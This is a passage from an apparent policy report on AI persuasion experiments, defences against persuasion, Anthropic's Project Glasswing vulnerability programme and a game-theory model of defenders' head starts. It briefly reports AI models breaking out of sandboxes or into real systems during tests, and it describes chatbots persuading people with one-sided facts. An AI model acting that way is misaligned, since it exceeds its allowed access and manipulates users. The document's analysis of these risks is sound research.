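That study had no human persuaders for comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set several leading models against debaters and canvassers who had strong reasons to win. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations.

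The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved opinion.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

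For the coaching, 43 debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

Speed explains much of the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the AI's speed and length themselves, but speed, length and the number of claims all fell together, so their effects can't be separated.

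In the last experiment, 18 canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the human had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but a conversation shortly before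 a vote, or weekly conversations, could matter more.

The participants had also volunteered for paid studies and typically spent 14 minutes in the political conversations. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, though the hundreds of millions of people who already use chatbots every week for other purposes might. Skilled human persuaders may also do better face to face, which these experiments did not test.

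### Inoculation against manipulation

Advocates of early release hope that people who meet weak manipulation will learn to resist stronger forms. Psychologists have studied a version of this idea since 1961, when William McGuire proposed inoculation theory by analogy with vaccines. Researchers warn people that somebody may try to mislead them, show them a weakened example and refute it. This should make a full-strength attempt easier to resist.

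Laboratory evidence supports the basic effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation reduced later persuasion by about 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment, so the average treated person resisted better than about two-thirds of untreated people. The analysis also found that protection extended to arguments the treatment had not mentioned. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, stresses this second finding.

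In the best-known field trial, researchers used YouTube advertisements to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos explaining tricks such as emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Within a day, about 22,000 people, including a control group, answered a single question asking them to identify a trick. Those who had seen a video did about 5% better. That gain is useful given the low cost per viewer, but the question didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or behaviour changed.

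The effect also fades. In experiments with *Bad News*, a game in which players use manipulation techniques themselves, players stayed better at judging false headlines for at least three months if researchers tested them regularly, probably because the tests served as reminders. Without the tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. A 2023 reanalysis of research on such games found that players had mainly become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, rather than better at telling true from false.

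### Labels and warnings about AI

Inoculation videos teach people to spot manipulative techniques such as scapegoating. The chatbots in the Hackenburg experiments were most persuasive when they offered many relevant facts, so someone who had learned from the videos might find nothing suspicious in the conversation. Resisting an argument that seems accurate is a different skill, and most of the evidence on inoculation does not cover it.

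One proposal is to label AI-written messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw it labelled as written by an AI, some saw it labelled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

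Earlier research is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which people preferred vaccine messages from health authorities to those labelled as AI-written, or rated an argument as less persuasive if they thought an AI had made it. In another experiment, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only if they did not know the source. Some of the disagreement may arise because people can be moved by a message they rate as unpersuasive.

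Warning people that AI can be used to persuade them has worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in attitude by about 48%. Averaged in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection.

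This is the most direct evidence that people can resist a persuasive chatbot, because the warning's effect did not differ significantly between factual and emotional appeals in the one experiment, of two, that compared them. One possible reason the results differ is that a label identifies who wrote a message, whereas the warning gives people a reason to doubt its balance, though one study used short messages and the other conversations.

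The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants saw the warning just before they talked to the AI, but people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it, and a campaign that wants to persuade voters has no reason to display one. Orchinik and Rand also did not test how well the warned participants judged which claims were true. Resisting the AI can be a mistake if it is right, for example when it is talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

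*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports the same problem after another exercise, in which people played the part of a model in training. They became harder to persuade in both ethical and unethical scenarios, although they viewed the ethical recommendations more favourably.

Everyday use of chatbots has not obviously made people immune to AI persuasion. The models in the 2026 experiments shifted British participants' views by about 14 points, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The issues and models differed from those of 2025, so the result doesn't rule out that people have learned some resistance while the models improved faster.

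### Why defences against persuasion are hard to build

The available defences against persuasion by chatbots reduce its effect only for some people and for a limited time, so somebody has to keep renewing them. A software company, by contrast, can repair a flaw once and send the patch to every customer. Persuasion can't be patched this way because chatbots persuade through people's willingness to change their minds when they hear reasons, which nobody would want to remove.

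The person being persuaded also has little sign that anything is wrong. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A hospital knows when ransomware has locked its computers, but a voter who has absorbed a few false claims may feel better informed. There may therefore be no public outcry like those that forced Facebook or the NHS to act.

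Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to detect machine-written text through metadata, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address, because these signals do not depend on the quality of the text. Metadata could expose a network of fake accounts, but it would not help with a chatbot that someone has chosen to use, where only the developer may know what instructions the model received.

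Legislators would also have to decide what to forbid. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. A chatbot that lies about the date of an election is an easy case, but one that gives 37 mostly accurate facts, all supporting one side, is much harder because lawyers, charities and political parties select their facts too. Claude was so effective at raising money for Save the Children because it was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

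## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: a cyber model given to defenders first

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the fullest test so far of releasing a dangerous capability to defenders first. It deals with software flaws, which are easier to fix than people's openness to persuasion. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers had patched 629 of them. Companies with early access probably fixed many more in their own products, but outsiders can't count those fixes.

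### What the model could do

A month before Glasswing began, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equivalent to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

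The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. They ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded with two flaws. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment. They doubted this would last long, and said Anthropic would have to consider further safeguards if a later model became good at writing exploits.

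According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and wrote many exploits without human help. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had patched the flaws in these three examples by the time Anthropic described them.

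The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on two cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. This is stronger evidence of the danger than a list of flaws, because an attacker who has found one flaw usually still has to work through the rest of a network. However, a simulation can't show how often the model would succeed against an organisation whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

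Anthropic withheld the model because it thought no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. It also expected other companies to build equivalent models soon, so it thought the delay would give defenders only a limited time to make repairs.

### Who received access, and how it widened

The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them and more than 40 other organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Starting with the makers of widely used software made sense because a fix to Windows or Linux can protect everyone who installs it, but hospitals and water companies had to wait for their suppliers' fixes.

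*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) refers to a later expansion to 150 more organisations. Anthropic also opened access in other ways.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| June | The public | Fable 5, with filters on cyber work |
| 21 August | Business customers | Code scans by Mythos 5 |
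| 6 October | Approved security professionals | Several models, in three tiers of access |
| 8 October | Approved open-source projects | Free scans by Anthropic's strongest models |

In August, Anthropic offered defenders Mythos 5's findings without direct access to the model, as The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) summarised it. Customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this restriction on the grounds that the greatest danger arises when a user can steer a model directly. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products on similar terms.

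This adds a useful kind of staged release, because it lets many more defenders benefit without trusting each of them with an offensive tool. It works less well for a security team that needs to test a whole network, which involves more than scanning code.

On the same day, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can speed up writing and testing patches, but the credits don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking those patches.

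### From a suspected flaw to a patch

The process worked well for a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source code library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. A patch is now available, but it protects a device only once somebody installs it.

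Most findings have not reached that stage. Claude first records a candidate, meaning any distinct crash or suspected flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the software's maintainers, who decide whether to write a patch. If maintainers ask, Anthropic sends them findings without this outside check.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard covering flaws of all severities in open-source software. The May figure for findings reviewed is estimated from the share that reviewers confirmed.

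| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | about 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Between those dates, they received reports of about 150 more flaws a week and patched about 23. By November, maintainers of 680 projects had received reports of 5,087 flaws and acknowledged 3,635 of them.

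In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they had before the flaws would be made public, some had made repairs without announcing them, and many were overloaded. The first reason was much weaker by November, because some severe flaws had gone more than 90 days without public disclosure. Anthropic gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

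Anthropic also said in May that severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it understates how long patching takes, because it leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch.

### What the true-positive rate covers

The dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2% for the 6,376 findings that the outside firms had reviewed, with 6,009 confirmed. The rate excludes the 31,590 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had checked. It also excludes the 3,225 findings, nearly two-thirds of all those reported, that Anthropic had sent to maintainers without an outside check.

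The rate of confirmed findings measures how often the model's findings were real bugs, whether or not they were new or important. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the affected code.

The model was less accurate at rating severity than at identifying real flaws. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as real by May but agreed that only 1,094 were that serious. This is still a high rate for an automated tool, and it would imply nearly 3,900 severe flaws among the candidates found by then. But a maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would spend more than a third of the time set aside for severe flaws on less urgent findings.

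### Why VulnCheck counts fewer repairs

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard for the same day, and calls the result "a staggering failure".

Both numbers come from Anthropic, but Garrity took his from its ledger, a list of individual findings. For each one, Anthropic publishes a hash, so that outsiders can later check that the company has not altered its description. It reveals the details only when the disclosure period ends. The 7,349 entries in November break down as follows:

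- 4,866 reported to maintainers
- 217 marked as fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

The gap most likely exists because the ledger still lists many patched flaws as reported rather than patched, since Anthropic has not yet published their details. VulnCheck's own data also suggest that 217 is too low. Garrity searched the ledger, security advisories and changes to Linux, and found 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known vulnerabilities) that credited Anthropic. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but software makers often publish the two together.

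Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates. This overstates the failure, since maintainers had not heard of most of those candidates and could not have fixed them. The comparison does show that candidates were being found much faster than the later steps were being completed. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. Two months later there were nearly 12,000 more findings and only 15 more entries marked as fixed.

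He also read the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The ledger's definition does not support this, because a duplicate is a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else has already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn instead.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and Anthropic sells the models and scanning tools that Glasswing advertises. VulnCheck's scrutiny is still useful because Anthropic chose what to count and few outsiders have checked the totals.

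### Firefox and curl

Mozilla had one of the best experiences with the model. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), but he later became much more sceptical.

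Mozilla was well prepared. Its staff had been working with Anthropic since February and had told the company which kinds of report were useful. Mozilla also controls every step from report to update, because it employs programmers who can write a fix and it sends the new version to hundreds of millions of people. Facebook had a similar advantage when it turned on encryption for all its users.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives the outcome for 34 of them. The project had assessed 25 of these, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six (about a quarter), all of low severity. The other nine were still waiting.

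The curl result does not directly contradict the 94.2% figure. VulnCheck links the curl reports to Anthropic's new scanner, which skips the outside review, and a maintainer may reject a genuine bug because no attacker could use it. One project is also a small sample. Still, the result shows how much checking a maintainer can have to do when reports arrive unreviewed.

### Overloaded maintainers

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and AI had already added to their work before Glasswing. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described how many AI-written reports were worthless. Rejecting them took time. Better models produce more correct reports, but each of these requires somebody to design a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they could keep up.

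Companies fixed their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by about the same time. Anthropic says companies were faster largely because they can order their staff to fix their own code, while an outside report has to wait for a volunteer.

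Anthropic's main response to the backlog was to make outside review optional. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Projects that join its OSS Scanner receive the model's reports as soon as a scan ends. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test of 97 findings, of which 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, praised the service.

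But the scanner moves the checking from paid security firms to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws, and those projects needed help least. A project with one tired volunteer gains little when reports arrive faster.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that AI laboratories should not use open-source software as a testing ground for their own benefit. It welcomed the use of outside firms to check findings, but wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to give maintainers much more support. The $4 million Anthropic donated at the launch can pay for people as well as computing, but it is not much for the number of projects involved.

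### What shortened the head start

The defenders' head start shrank in several steps. On 22 May, Anthropic was still saying that no company had good enough safeguards to release a model of Mythos Preview's class to the public. In June, about two months after Glasswing began, the public got access to Fable 5, a model of that class. Its filters blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders, so public users still could not do everything the Glasswing partners could.

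Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic loosened them over time. In early tests, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the new filters were just as robust. When they block a cyber request, an older model answers instead.

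OpenAI was making similar decisions. It runs trusted-access programmes for defenders and restricted the cyber features of its model GPT-6 Astra. Because both companies could release such a model, neither could decide alone how long defenders' head start would last.

Anthropic had discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials by the launch. In August it said it was expanding Glasswing with the US government, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. That could help the places where repairs take longest, such as power stations.

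Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, was the clearest sign that the head start was running out. For reports made from January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a severe flaw, and 45 days for other flaws.

Anthropic reasoned that if one model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Keeping the flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else will discover it in that time, and Anthropic no longer believed this. It reported that rediscovery was becoming more common but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot judge how fast the danger is growing.

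Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is making a similar change more gradually. It will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

A shorter deadline may speed up repairs. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure did so in the 2000s, but their evidence came mostly from a time when software makers received far fewer reports. If a maintainer is already behind, a shorter deadline could make a flaw public before there is a patch. Anthropic says it will include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where it can, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many findings, and allow more time for critical infrastructure.

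### Attacks and the rise in published flaws

Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic reported. By November, VulnCheck had identified attacks on two of the 442 CVEs credited to the company. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, software for running websites, that let a visitor without an account read a site's database.

Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because the programme worked, since a flaw that defenders find and repair first is less useful to an attacker. The count cannot show which explanation is right, because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and gives no information about flaws that attackers found by themselves.

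There is other evidence that attackers were using AI in the second half of 2026, though it does not show how much damage they did. A September report listed in Anthropic's *Security* describes attempts over the previous eight months to use Claude for malicious purposes. In November, Google's threat researchers reported an exposed server holding exploit_agent, a set of tools for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons. Models also broke into real systems during laboratories' tests, but these were accidents rather than criminal attacks.

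The number of severe flaws that software makers publish rose sharply after Glasswing began. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. It left out less reputable sources because their reports are often unreliable. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

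Epoch AI thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in published flaws, but that greater interest in looking for them may have contributed too. Software makers may have searched harder, with whatever tools they had, because Anthropic had frightened them. The figures also leave out flaws that a company found and fixed without telling anyone.

A rise in published flaws usually means that makers are repairing years-old weaknesses. But a patch can also help attackers, as the honeypot study of 2002 and 2003 found. Organisations that install updates slowly, as many English hospitals did in 2017, may therefore be in more danger for a while even though the software is improving.

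### What early access added

Much of this work could be done without Mythos. The publicly available Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source software by March. Another company, Aisle, had used its own AI agent to find three in OpenSSL. The dashboard covers everything Claude models have found since November 2025, so some of the 629 patches fixed flaws that a public model had found.

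In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that "almost none" of its findings had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. His complaint about secrecy was fair, though Anthropic had a good reason not to publish flaws that anyone could still exploit. He gave no data for his claim about other models, and a reader of his blog pointed out that nobody could be sure of it without the details he said were missing.

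The available comparisons suggest that Mythos models are better, by an uncertain amount:

- Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox and Opus 4.6 found 22, but Opus 4.6 had only two weeks and the two searches may have differed in other ways.
- Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that were already public, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.
- A security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

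The second comparison is the most controlled, but it comes from Anthropic, and the models' training data may have described some of the old flaws. The third comes from a firm that Anthropic did not name. If that comparison's figure is typical, at least one other model could have found five of every six bugs.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The gain was in speed and quantity, since such researchers are rare and no team of them could have found 271 flaws in the same time. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security said that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Firefox, so a browser that one model has searched thoroughly may still have flaws that the next model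 can find.

Early access probably helped most where a partner could repair its own software quickly. Mozilla's 271 fixes reached users about two months before the public could use any model of this class. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws in their software, and the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Anthropic has not published how many of the flaws the partners found are now fixed.

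Private repairs could easily outnumber public ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems by the end of November, almost 30 times the number of patches on its dashboard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the scale was representative of what AI was finding across the industry. If so, the dashboard shows the slowest part of the work. However, nobody has independently checked the figure or said how many of the problems were serious.

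The case for early access is weaker in open-source software. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a model that finds more flaws adds little until somebody can repair them. Opus 4.6 would also have produced a long backlog.

Some of the benefit may have come from the announcement of what Mythos Preview could do, rather than from access to it. Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with publicly available models.

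## How long a head start defenders need and how long they get

Project Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public could use a model of its class, and the public version had filters. Whether such a head start is long enough depends on how fast defenders can repair software and how soon attackers get an equivalent model. Estimates of both exist for software flaws, but they do not apply to pathogens or deepfakes, because vaccines and laws take much longer than software repairs.

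### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor endless

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a similar problem, in which a public body such as CERT learns of a software flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The software's maker then decides when to release a patch. If the public body discloses the flaw at once, attackers learn of it before a patch exists. If it never discloses the flaw, the maker has little reason to hurry, since its customers suffer much of the damage from an attack. The best policy is to set a disclosure deadline that gives the maker time to write a patch but is short enough to make it start work.

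*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which such a deadline protects people. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the maker must finish the patch before attackers find the flaw independently, and deriving an exploit from the patch must take attackers longer than users need to install it. AI makes all three less likely to hold. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. Otherwise the update may alert them to a flaw they would never have found.

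### A race between two pipelines

Landolt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI laboratory. In their game, the laboratory chooses W, the number of weeks for which defenders have a new AI model while attackers have only its predecessor. Setting W to zero means a public release. The laboratory can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole 48 weeks of the game.

Defenders have to find a flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers have to find the flaw, write an exploit and attack. Once a patch is out, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new software with the old. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds.

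A week of attacks on a flaw does damage

d(1 − c),

where d is the damage if nobody has installed the patch, which Landolt and colleagues set at 1, and c is the share of users who have installed it. After the patch ships, c rises by 0.11 a week, so everyone has it after about nine weeks. The laboratory's payoff is

U(W) = u(W) − kW.

Here u(W) is the defenders' welfare, which falls as expected damage rises and falls slightly with each step they take. The laboratory also loses k for every week it delays. Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find how both sides would act for each possible W, then pick the W with the highest payoff.

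A short calculation shows how a head start changes the race. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average, and the averages for successive steps add up. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview gives either side a 0.31 chance of finding a flaw in a given week, and gives attackers a 0.26 chance of writing an exploit. An attacker therefore needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.

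For defenders, the weekly chances are 0.31 for building a patch and 0.37 for testing it. With a week for shipping, they need

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, his chances fall to 0.22 and 0.14 and he needs 11.7 weeks, so defenders ship their patch first. The table shows the same calculation for other models. Its last column adds the four and a half weeks it takes for half of users to install the patch.

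| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Exploit ready (weeks) | Patch shipped (weeks) | Half of users protected (weeks) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | 39.2 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 14.7 |

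Defenders can ship a fix before attackers have an exploit and still not protect most users in time. Even when only defenders have Mythos Preview, the average attacker has an exploit three weeks before half of users are safe. If both sides have it, the gap is more than seven weeks.

Landolt and colleagues say that the attacker is ready before the defender ships a patch, and attribute this to the defender's longer pipeline. Their estimates contradict this for the two oldest models. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender ships more than four weeks before the attacker is ready. The order changes with later models because the estimated chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the chances of building and testing a patch rose only about threefold. The longer pipeline can't explain the change, because if every success rate rose by the same factor,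 both sides would speed up almost equally.

Other evidence suggests Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

### The best window and what it achieves

Landolt and colleagues find that the best window for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The window probably doubles because defenders can take only one step a week. At 10.2 weeks per flaw, shipping two patches takes about 20 weeks.

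The 24-week window improves the defenders' welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release. The delay reduces the laboratory's payoff by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the net gain is about 2.3, roughly the damage from two weeks of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. The frequency of attacks falls by only about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, so most attacks still happen even with the best possible head start.

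Giving both sides the same better model helps defenders even less. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' welfare barely changes. In this game, the 24-week window only brings the frequency of attacks back to what it was when everyone had GPT-4o.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

The success rates behind these results are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark scores and other published evidence. To allow for error, they drew 150 sets of rates from the range of the five answers. For one flaw, a temporary window was best in 95% of the draws and usually lasted between 9 and 15 weeks. But all five answers came from one AI model and can share the same mistake, so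 the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The assumption about installation also looks optimistic. It comes from a report that software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, and the game treats every user as safe after that time. Some users take longer than the average and are still exposed. The game also uses the same installation time for a browser and a power station.

Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values. In a test with invented capabilities, only part of that range produced a best window between zero and the full 48 weeks, and they chose their value of 0.05 from that part. For Mythos Preview, a temporary window was best at every cost they tried, but its length varied with the cost. Their results therefore support some head start more strongly than they support the specific figure of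 24 weeks.

The game also assumes that the laboratory admits only defenders, and that attackers get nothing better until the laboratory releases its model. It leaves out dishonest partners, theft of the weights and, most importantly, a rival publishing an equivalent model. It also favours defenders by letting them see exactly how far the attacker has got, but it exaggerates the harm by having the attacker ignore the cost and risk of attacking.

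### How far open-weight models trail

Defenders lose their head start when anyone can download an equivalent model, if not sooner. By then, attacks may also be cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

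Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with what researchers test. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that, on an index of general capability, the best open-weight models had been four months behind since January. CAISI (2026), an American government centre that tests AI models, put V4-Pro about eight months behind.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released in February. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, one of these February models. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2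 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

These figures describe models from before Mythos Preview's sudden improvement, and AISI warned that they could not be used to predict how quickly open-weight developers would match it. Evidence from GLM-5.3, which followed in August, supports two different answers to that question.

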